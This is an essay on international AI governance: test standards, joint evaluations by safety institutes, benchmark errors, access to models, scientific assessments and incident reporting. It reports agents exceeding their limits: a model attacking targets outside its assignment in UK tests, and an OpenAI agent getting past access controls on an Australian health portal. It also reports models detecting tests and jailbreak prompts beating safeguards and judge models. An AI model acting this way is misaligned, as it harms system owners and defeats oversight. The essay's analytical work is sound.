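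Countries that rely on each other's test results need a shared written procedure for testing. If a British institute tests a model and Japan wants to act on the findings, Japanese officials must know exactly what the testers measured. A country that tests only for its own purposes can use another method without harming anyone, though it loses the benefit of comparing its results with those of other countries.

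Management processes can differ more. EN 18286 is for "EU AI Act regulatory purpose", according to its title, although ISO and IEC had already published a general standard for managing AI in 2023. A company that follows both has more paperwork, but the cost falls mostly on the company and its customers. Processes that connect companies or governments in different countries, such as a joint incident response plan, have less room to differ.

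Thresholds are the hardest technical standards to share. Countries can reasonably set different limits for a recruitment tool, because the people it might treat unfairly live mostly where employers use it. But when an AI system could cause a catastrophe across borders, one country's lax threshold endangers everyone and may attract developers. Each country that hosts developers therefore has some reason to be less strict than the others, so a common threshold will need enforcement.

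Fort assigns safety thresholds to the Seoul signatories because they have similar values. That would make agreement easier, but it would leave out China, which hosts some of the leading developers. For catastrophic risks, the states that host frontier developers need a common minimum, which each could exceed. A minimum requires less agreement on values than a full standard. Two governments with different views on free speech might both refuse to let a company release a system that helps people make a pandemic virus. Each would still need a way to check that the other was applying the limit.

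### The case for competing standards

Even where a single standard would eventually be best, agreeing on it too early could be a mistake. AI changes quickly, and a committee may choose a test procedure before anyone knows which procedures work. Once companies have built their systems and trained their staff around it, they will resist switching to a better one. If several countries try different procedures first, all can learn from the results.

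A simple calculation shows what this could be worth. Suppose three states plan five years ahead and can choose among three test procedures, each with an independent 50% chance of working.

| Approach | Expected years with a working procedure, per state |
|---|---|
| All use one procedure for five years | 2.5 |
| All use one, and replace it after two years if it does not work | 3.25 |
| Each tries a different one, and after two years all adopt one that works | 3.6 |

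In the last case, the chance that at least one procedure works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Each state expects one good year out of the first two, and then 3 × 0.875, or about 2.6, out of the next three. Competition therefore does best, but states that share one procedure and are willing to replace it early can get two-thirds of its advantage over a fixed standard. They would lose that gain under ISO's usual five-year review cycle. A committee worried about locking in a poor rule could start by scheduling an earlier review.

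The calculation assumes that the states will learn from two years of use whether a procedure works. If they learn nothing, they can only guess again, and all three approaches give 2.5 years. The assumption is often reasonable for test procedures, because researchers can deliberately put flaws into an AI system and see which procedures find them.

Countries cannot readily judge thresholds on catastrophic risk by comparing their results. Suppose one country's threshold leaves a 1% annual chance of catastrophe and another's leaves 3%. The first country would have a 98% chance of getting through two years without a catastrophe and the second a 94% chance, so two quiet years would provide almost no evidence about which threshold was better. Waiting for a catastrophe to provide that evidence would defeat the purpose of having thresholds.

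Using different test procedures can also reduce the risk that every test misses the same problem. If a developer had to pass all three procedures in the example, there would be an 87.5% chance from the first day that at least one of them worked. But the developer would have to pay for three sets of tests, which may be worthwhile for a few frontier models but not for every recruitment tool.

If developers could choose which procedure to pass, they would have reason to choose the easiest, and competition would weaken the tests. States that want to learn from their differences should therefore choose the procedures themselves and publish the results. They also need a common vocabulary before they begin. If one country counts a refusal to shut down as a failure and another does not, nobody can tell which country's procedure found more failures.

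## Evaluation science and shared scientific assessment

A technical standard can require every laboratory to run the same 500 tasks, but someone first has to find out which tasks reveal a dangerous system. Researchers call this work evaluation science, and it yields four distinct products. A method is a way of testing a model, such as giving it a malicious request and checking whether it refuses. Tools are the software and question sets used to apply the method. Results record what a particular model did. An agreed reading is several governments' shared judgment about what the results mean for risk.

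| Product | Who can make it | Who can exclude whom | How contributions combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | One capable team | The team can exclude everyone until it publishes | Best shot |
| Tools | One team for the software; native speakers for the questions in each language | The owner can withhold the software or the questions | Best shot for software, closer to a sum for languages |
| Results | Anyone, for a model whose files are public; otherwise only testers whom the developer admits | The developer can exclude testers, and testers can keep their findings private | Best shot for the first result, then a sum in which each further check adds less |
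| Agreed reading | Any group can write one, but each government decides whether to accept it | Whoever picks the authors can leave out a country's scientists | Weaker link among the states that host developers |

The first institute to test a model establishes a finding and the next mostly adds confidence in it, so their tests contribute to the public good in different ways. A shared interpretation of the results depends on acceptance by the states with the most to lose from it. If the American or Chinese government rejects it, agreement among all other governments will do little to change how developers in that country behave.

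### Three tests by ten institutes

In December 2025, the international network of AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

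The network has published three joint tests, whose division of labour Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reconstructed from the published reports. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. An exercise on languages and cybersecurity followed in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025, without the United States. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser.)

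The later exercises were mainly meant to improve methods. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual one, in which the institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had about 700 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes, private information or copyright violations, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore's institute ran every test. Another AI model, the "judge", graded the answers, and staff at the institutes then graded them again in the languages they knew.

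Human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. But the human and automatic grades differed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin.

When the Japanese institute gave one set of 400 prompts to both models, human graders found 111 of the 800 answers unacceptable. The judge passed 59 of those 111, and it never failed an answer that the humans accepted. Relying on the judge alone would therefore have produced a failure rate of 6.5%, compared with the human graders' 13.9%. The judges' most common mistake across languages was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In a French test, a model told not to reveal the password "Delta012" replied that it could not disclose the password but could confirm that it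 was not "Delta012". The judge counted this as a success.

Human graders also disagreed. The French and English graders saw similar answers about how to disable copyright protection, but only the French grader thought the instructions were detailed enough to use. Canada's institute found that one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry no longer described an offence, because his copyright in Canada had expired in 2016. A question set that one country writes for everyone will contain mistakes like this, so tools need contributions from many places even if one team can write the software.

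Agents proved harder to grade. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore. The UK led a separate test on cybersecurity. In the Singapore-led test, two agents faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that nobody was harmed. The better agent behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and the other in 23%. One judge model disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and a second disagreed in 23% to 41%. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judge models classified the request as harmless.

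These pass rates are rough. With 156 tasks and a true rate of 46%, chance could move the measured rate by about 8 percentage points either way, so small differences between languages mean little. Each test also ran only once per language and model. Some agents detected that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently with a real bank account.

Two institutes changed the set-up to see what affected the results. Korea varied the setting that controls how random a model's answers are and found no significant difference in safety. France used another model and rewrote the judge's instructions. Singapore and Korea were then able to study data leakage, a problem the network had noticed, without the other members. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents leak data during 12 routine office tasks, even when nobody is trying to steal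 it.

### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each of the three exercises also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's part grew from grading Kiswahili answers to writing ten new fraud tasks and the tools they required, but the records include no case of Kenya running a model. Canada's position was similar, so low income cannot fully explain Kenya's limited role. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

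The automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, and Kenya had no control over the scoring system. This division of labour left the people best placed to notice the errors with the least power to fix them, though Adan and colleagues do not claim that it caused the errors. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test.

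It matters little which institute runs a test if the aim is only to obtain a result, but it matters for checking, because an institute that has never run a test cannot easily repeat another's. Computing power is not always the obstacle. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, one of which needed only about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips. A Spanish-led study of fetal scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade chip, yet none of the African hospitals took part in the analysis. Among the twelve projects, African teams that designed a test without controlling the funding, computers or model access gained at most partial independence. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

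### What one institute did alone

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has produced some of the same goods without partners. Its software for running evaluations, Inspect, has been free to download since 2024, so a ministry or university anywhere can use it without AISI's permission. Singapore also published Moonshot, the toolkit it used for the network's tests, and both tools fit the best-shot rule.

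AISI has also tested frontier models that the network as a whole never saw. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports on AISI's pre-release evaluation of an OpenAI model. In a simulated network, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software that they relied on. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, so these figures do not describe the publicly available product.

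This evaluation bears more directly on catastrophic risk than either of the network's two later tests, which mostly measured everyday harms. It was possible because OpenAI gave one trusted institute an unreleased model without some of its safeguards. Ten institutes would have found it harder to get that access. But AISI could not have graded answers in Farsi, Korean and Telugu as well as the network did. National work seems better suited to studying the most dangerous capabilities, and joint work to checking whether safeguards work across languages and legal systems.

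Almost nobody else can check AISI's result, because another government would need the same unreleased model, the same simulated network and OpenAI's agreement to remove the filters.

### When the measurements are wrong

Several widely used measurements turned out to be faulty or unstable in 2026. In June, the research group Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems that developers use to compare models. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

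SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. OpenAI produced it in 2024 by paying software developers to weed out bad problems from an earlier version. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, the ones that models often failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole benchmark, even if the other 362 have no faults. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

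METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR reported a correction that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which had become inadequate for measuring the best models. A government that wanted stricter rules for models with a time horizon above 24 hours could not use these estimates to determine which models the rules covered.

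These organisations each deserve some credit for publishing their errors. But the errors show a disadvantage of shared inputs, since a bad benchmark misleads all its users at once. A developer may release a model too early because a faulty test missed a dangerous skill, or delay a safe one because the test exaggerated its skills.

### Why too few people check

In an invented example, ten countries rely on a test result that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and each would lose 10 units if it were. A second institute could repeat the test for 3 units and would catch 70% of errors. Repeating it is worth 0.10 × 0.70 × 10, or 0.7 units, to each country and 7 units to all ten. The countries should therefore pay for it together, since none would gain enough to pay for it alone.

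After two tests, the chance of an undetected error has fallen to 3%, so a third would be worth only 2.1 units to the ten countries but would cost 3. The network therefore needs only one member to repeat each test, though each member would prefer that another do it.

The benefit also depends on the second institute making different mistakes from the first. In the multilingual exercise, Japan and Australia ran some tests themselves, but they used the same translated prompts and the same settings, apart from slight differences in the computing environment. Repeating tests this way can reveal a software problem in Singapore, but not a bad translation that all three institutes used.

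Researchers have less private incentive to check results than to produce original work. The first team to find a dangerous capability attracts attention and perhaps funding, while a team that confirms the finding gets little of either. Correcting a benchmark can even be unwelcome, because new scores are no longer comparable with earlier ones. For example, the hardest tier of FrontierMath had 43 problems after Epoch's update, down from 50.

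Question sets can also lose value through use. If testers publish their questions, the questions may end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well from memory. Keeping the questions secret avoids this but prevents outsiders from finding errors in them. SWE-bench Verified was public and suffered from memorisation. Epoch keeps most of FrontierMath private, and its many errors remained until 2026. In economic terms, a published question set is partly rival, because one developer's training can reduce its value to every later tester.

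A sensible compromise would be for an institute to show its questions to one or two outside checkers before using them. The questions would then be a club good, but the corrected results could still be public.

### Secrecy and access to models

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight principles for evaluations that the network's members have agreed on. Among other things, evaluators should state their objectives in advance, publish their methods so that others can repeat the work, and report how uncertain their results are. These principles are sound and uncontroversial, but the members could not agree on how much to share when the methods themselves are dangerous.

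A repeatable test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon would contain questions and good answers about biological weapons. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute has since proposed "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would publish their purpose and general method but withhold sensitive data sets and any tricks they have found for getting past a model's safeguards. This is reasonable, but it gives outsiders the least opportunity to check the tests that matter most. The network's first best-practice guide, completed in 2026, covers less sensitive matters such as choosing benchmarks, recording results and drawing out a model's best performance.

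Access to the models is the tighter limit, and one government can restrict another's access. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The stated reason was to ensure the models were secure before companies shared them with partners. Anthropic had already withheld the latest version of Mythos, a powerful model, from AISI without explaining why.

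The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported on 11 October that the US had reversed the restriction. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that, when asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said a country relying on somebody else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

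AISI is the best-funded body of its kind, yet for a few weeks its most valuable work depended on a decision in Washington. A state without frontier developers can have excellent methods and tools but still lack results without access to the models. It can gain some independence by testing open-weight models, but those are not always the most capable. Access would be more secure under an agreement with the host state that set out when the host could suspend it.

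### Why an agreed reading may need joint authors

If AISI publishes a prompt that makes a model reveal passwords, a sceptical engineer in Beijing can test it without trusting AISI or having taken part in the research. A scientific assessment, by contrast, depends on its authors' judgments about which studies deserve weight, how to treat harms that have not yet happened, and how much evidence should worry a government. Nobody can rerun those judgments on a computer, so readers pay more attention to who made them.

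Governments sometimes accept foreign judgments. Health ministries that rely on American drug approvals, for example, gain a medicine and give up little. But a government that accepts a rival's warning about AI may have to slow down its own companies, and it has good reason to suspect the rival's motives. Joint authorship is most useful in that situation, because a government will find it harder to dismiss a conclusion that its own scientists helped to reach.

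Two international assessments now exist. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, at the first AI safety summit, held in the UK in November 2023, to summarise research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The first full edition came out in January 2025. The second followed in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the text. The 2026 edition warned that testing before release had become harder because models more often recognise when they are in a test, as the network's agents had done.

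The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise existing research every year without telling governments which policies to adopt. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, reports that all 193 member states supported the resolution creating the panel, that it has 40 researchers from different regions and disciplines, and that it released its first assessment on 1 July 2026. The Global Dialogue, a UN meeting of governments in Geneva, was due to discuss AI governance the following week.

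| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate from | Governments at the 2023 summit | UN General Assembly |
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | AI's opportunities, risks and effects |
| Authors | More than 100 experts under one chair | 40 panel members |
| Output by October 2026 | Two full editions and some shorter updates | One assessment |

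In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered an intergovernmental "Commission on Frontier AI" modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where government representatives and scientists approve the main summary line by line. They thought this process could give a text legitimacy but worried about applying it to AI. The latest IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI is much thinner. When less of the science is settled, governments can more easily push the text towards their own interests. Ho and colleagues therefore suspected that smaller, less formal panels might cope better with rapid change.

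The Safety Report is closer to the informal alternative described by Ho and colleagues. Its writers can publish conclusions that some governments dislike, which makes the report more useful but easier for those governments to ignore. The UN panel has a wider mandate and produced an assessment within a year of its creation, so broad membership has not made it as slow as Ho and colleagues might have feared. A harder test is whether any government will change a policy because of the assessment, and three months is too short a time to tell.

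Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led a session of the Geneva meeting, wants to link the panel with the network of institutes. The institutes have measurements, and the panel has members from countries outside the network. The panel and the network would have to protect the measurements from national bargaining. NIST (2026), the parent body of the American institute, wrote that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for high-quality measurement in the network's discussions, and other members no doubt promote their own countries' interests too, though less openly.

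Scientists can also write joint reports without a government mandate. The 2025 World Internet Conference report had co-leaders from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge. Such reports are not binding, but officials on both sides can use them to see which claims their own experts already accept.

### One joint laboratory or several national ones

Ho and colleagues also proposed an "AI Safety Project", an international laboratory that would bring leading researchers together and give them large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. They compared it to CERN and the ITER fusion reactor. They argued that each country will probably spend too little on safety research because it is a public good, and that a joint project would let many countries contribute. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone and could license any commercial inventions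 to its members on favourable terms.

They raised two objections to the project themselves. It might draw scarce safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, where the researchers can watch development closely and influence it. Companies might also refuse access to their models, because a visiting researcher could copy one or learn how to rebuild it.

Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts at both a company and the project, which would ease the first problem. For the second, they suggest restricting membership and dividing up sensitive information. They also point out that much research does not need full access to the newest models. Testers can look for dangerous behaviour through an ordinary connection to a company's servers. Interpretability researchers need a model's internal files, but an older model may be enough.

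These remedies weaken the case for a single laboratory. Studying older models, or testing new ones remotely, costs far less than building CERN's machines, and national institutes already do it. The British body was still a proposed task force when Ho and colleagues wrote, so they could not compare their project with a working national laboratory.

Adding members also makes access harder, because developers and their governments would worry about the greater risk of leaks. If each participating institute independently had a 2% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak among ten institutes would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Earlier in 2026 the United States blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. An international laboratory that depended on those models would have suddenly lost access to them.

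A joint laboratory might still be worthwhile if safety research came to need equipment that no single government would pay for, or if rival states would trust only a body that neither controlled. Supporters would have to say which reason they have in mind. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found five different concepts behind the phrase "CERN for AI" and no consistent view of what such a body should do.

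For now, joint funding would probably be more useful for checking existing work than for making new discoveries. National institutes and companies have their own reasons to look for new methods and dangerous capabilities, but little reason to repeat each other's work. A common fund could pay one institute to repeat another's most important tests and pay native speakers to correct the test questions in their languages. Researchers could stay at their current institutions, and each developer would have to give access to only one more tester.

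## Incident databases and cross-border notification

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, researching Australian spending on medicine for an internal test, opened non-public files on a government server. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. When testing fails to catch such behaviour in advance, other people need to learn of the failure in time to act on it, or at least to avoid repeating it.

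"Incident reporting" can mean three services. A public archive collects past harms so that engineers and legislators can study them. A confidential report gives a regulator an account of what went wrong inside a company. An urgent warning alerts the victim, and perhaps others who run the same software, to a current problem.

| Service | Useful speed | Who is shut out | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
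| Public archive | Months | Nobody | The number of cases people find and record |
| Confidential report | Days | Everyone except the regulator and those it tells | Companies' candour and the regulator's skill |
| Urgent warning | Hours | At first, everyone except those at risk | The slowest person in the chain |

Of the three services, only the archive is a public good from the start. A warning about a security flaw in a server has to be exclusive until somebody fixes the flaw, because attackers could use a public warning to find it. The same facts can become public later, so one incident may pass through all three services.

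### What the archives record

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, modeling it on the way aviation records accidents. Anyone can submit a link to a published account of harm involving AI. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with one already in the database. Each incident gets a number, a title, a date, a short description and the names of those who allegedly built, deployed or were harmed by the system. Some entries also have a classification, such as one that links a system's goal and methods to the way it failed.

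The Medicare case appears to be incident 1707 in the AI Incident Database's *government of australia* listing, with five news reports attached. A phishing campaign dated November 2025 is incident 1275. If incidents are numbered in order of entry, the editors have been adding about 40 a month.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated archive, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news from around the world for articles about AI-related harm and groups those that describe the same event. The OECD defines an incident as an event that has caused harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so.

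The OECD also published a common reporting framework in 2025, a form with 29 criteria including the date, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the AI system. A government can adopt the form and keep the completed reports to itself. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that his database helped lay the foundations for the framework, and that the framework has led to work on incident standards at ISO and at ETSI, a European standards body.

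Both archives depend on journalists, which can delay their records, as the Medicare incident shows. The database dates the incident to 18 June, but nobody outside OpenAI could have submitted it before the government went public on 24 September. News-based archives also omit most near misses, because journalists rarely report blocked intrusions, and seldom include an incident's technical cause. Changes in the totals are also hard to interpret. Recorded incidents could rise from forty to eighty a month because AI systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because more reporters cover them.

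These are good reasons to want reports from the companies themselves. McGregor had expected companies and governments to share their own records in a federation of databases. Eight years later, he writes that the federation "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

### What companies must report

The main legal duties differ in what triggers them and in who receives the report.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does it go further? |
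|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | Authority of the member state where it happened | To the European Commission |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents of the same kinds; the Code of Practice also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cyber breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Possibly within the EU |
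| California, SB 53 | A narrow list of "critical safety incidents", such as loss of control that causes injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority in the 24-hour case | The Office may tell the federal government |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty to tell other countries |

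The first row matters little for now because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties in the second row have applied since August 2025, but the exact deadlines are in the Code, which companies sign voluntarily.

None of these laws requires a regulator to warn a foreign government. A company in San Francisco could report an incident to California on time without anyone telling a victim in another country.

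The thresholds for reporting are also high. McGregor points out that the EU and California require reports only of the most serious or safety-critical cases. This keeps regulators from being overwhelmed by minor reports, but it leaves out many of the small failures from which they could learn with the least harm. In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that would define the full range of events from vulnerabilities to catastrophes and create a path to federal reporting. McGregor expects a hard political fight over its terms and thresholds.

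*Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's summary of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, attributes much of the difficulty to differing definitions of an incident. Some definitions count only proven damage and leave out near misses, and some cover only malfunctions and leave out deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed. The report recommends a broad definition with graduated duties, under which companies must report severe incidents and may choose to report near misses.

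### Ninety-two days in the Medicare case

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the affair from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November. The sequence below is in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
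| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
| 19 September | By now the Prime Minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute know | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

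The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it got past the access controls and read both public and non-public files. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that it also wrote files to an internal server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the incident minor.

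The delay was still risky. For four weeks, OpenAI knew about a security flaw in a government server that the government was unaware of, and someone with worse intentions could have found and used it during that time.

#### Whether any rule required earlier notice

On the published facts, no AI law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner, and Australia itself had no AI law that applied. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes how the country's National AI Plan dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails and relied on existing, technology-neutral laws. Australian privacy law requires notice of serious data breaches, but the duty falls on the organisation holding the personal information. Here that would have been Services Australia, and no personal information is known to have leaked.

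The incident does not fit California's list either. Nobody was hurt, and no public account describes the agent deceiving OpenAI itself, which is another trigger. New York's law had not yet taken effect. The EU's Code of Practice is the closest fit, since it mentions cyberattacks and sets a five-day reporting limit. But it is doubtful that such a limited intrusion counts as serious, and a report under the Code would have gone to Brussels.

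OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that the law left notification to their discretion, and said they would welcome a legal duty to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Nobody has settled whether the intrusion itself was lawful. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. But Australia prohibits computer intrusion, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported in September that a taskforce would consider whether there had been an offence. The federal police later said they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of a case is little evidence of whether the intrusion was lawful.

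#### What a shared system would have changed

As a rough estimate from the dates, a working contact list would have removed nine days of delay. This assumes that a reporting deadline had run from 12 August, that OpenAI had used all the time allowed, and that its report had gone to Services Australia, which had taken nine days to escalate it, as it did before.

| Change | When the Prime Minister's office learns | Days since the breach |
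|---|---|---|
| None | 19 September | 92 |
| Contact list only | 10 September | 83 |
| 15-day deadline only | 5 September | 78 |
| 72-hour deadline only | 24 August | 66 |
| 72-hour deadline and contact list | 15 August | 57 |
| Both, and OpenAI detects the breach within a day | 23 June | 4 |

A strict deadline would have saved 26 days, and better addressing another nine. Most of the delay came before either side knew about the incident, when no international agreement on notification could have helped. OpenAI found it only in a retrospective review of what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and Services Australia's own defences had not detected it. OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

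The estimate also favours the 72-hour rule, because it assumes the clock starts when a company first records the incident. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". If a law lets the clock start only after a company has finished investigating, a short deadline may achieve little. A better rule would require a brief first notice once a company reasonably suspects an incident, with details to follow.

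The nine-day delay inside the government was the easiest to avoid. OpenAI had emailed an address that the public uses to report security weaknesses, and about 36 hours passed before anyone saw the message in a daily check. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness in about 10 hours, down from two and a half years. If that is roughly right, attackers could have found and exploited this one several times before anyone read the email. OpenAI had better contacts, since HeadTopics notes that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

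A shared database would have made little difference to Australia's own response, but it might have helped other governments. OpenAI's review also found activity on other Australian government websites, so the company could see a pattern across sites that an agency would at best have seen as one odd visitor. If OpenAI had filed a report in August that other governments could read, they could have searched their own logs for similar visits.

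### Why companies and governments keep quiet

A company that honestly reports a harm creates evidence for anyone who wants to sue it, because a claimant must establish a harm to win damages. McGregor thinks this is the main reason companies have not built the federation he hoped for. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits awaiting the result. Many companies prefer to record "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which describe the fault without calling it a harm.

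The experts at The Future Society's meeting also mentioned damage to reputation and attention from regulators. Antitrust law was another concern they raised, since competitors who meet to discuss their failures may look like they are colluding.

Sometimes no single party has all the information about an incident. A developer knows its model but may never see how a customer uses it, while the customer sees the damage without knowing what caused it. Confidentiality clauses can stop them from sharing what they know. The Medicare case was unusually simple in this respect because OpenAI both built and ran the agent.

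Governments also have motives to stay silent, as when a state hides an outbreak to protect its trade. Reporting that an agent broke into a public server also reveals that the server was badly defended. The tabled messages show that Australian officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. The government later published 18 recommendations from its review of the incident but withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Other countries can therefore adopt the recommendations, but they can't check whether the findings support them.

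A state that hosts developers has a further reason. Passing on a report about one of its companies could cost that company foreign customers.

### Confidentiality, protection and penalties

Keeping incident reports confidential addresses the fear of publicity, and California exempts its reports from public-records requests. But confidentiality also prevents others from learning from the incidents. The Future Society proposes that trusted intermediaries, modelled on the centres through which companies already share information on cyberattacks, remove the names from reports and share the rest.

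Removing the names from an incident report may not hide much, because there are so few frontier developers. Readers of an anonymous report about an advanced agent breaking into a health portal would have had only a handful of companies to guess from. An urgent warning can't be anonymous, because the victim has to know that the affected server is its own and whom to call with questions.

Legal protection deals with the fear of lawsuits. An invented example gives a sense of how it interacts with penalties. Let R be what a company loses by reporting an incident, q the chance that the incident comes out anyway if it stays silent, and P the penalty for concealment. The company reports if

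R ≤ q × (R + P)

With R at $10 million and q at 20%, the penalty must reach $40 million for reporting to cost a company no more than concealment on average. If the law shields companies that report on time, halving their loss to $5 million, while those caught concealing still face the full $10 million plus the penalty, a penalty of $15 million is enough. If q also rises to 50%, reporting costs no more than concealment on average even without a penalty.

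The chance of discovery therefore deserves as much attention as the fine. In October, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, Xinhua reports. These experts would make concealment harder and might also lead to incidents being noticed sooner. Whistleblower protection, which The Future Society recommends, has a similar effect and costs less.

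Australia seems to be moving toward a mix of penalties and protections, but has not adopted one yet. Albanese has described reporting as mandatory, but the recommendation says only that the government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. It creates no duty and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, and HeadTopics expects companies that report promptly to receive some protection from penalties.

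Another recommendation could discourage developers from reporting incidents. The government will consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, which could cover a developer that took no reasonable measures to stop its model from acting harmfully, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. McGregor argues that people in aviation report failures because they expect to learn from them rather than be punished. A developer facing prosecution would seek legal advice before asking its engineers to investigate the failure.

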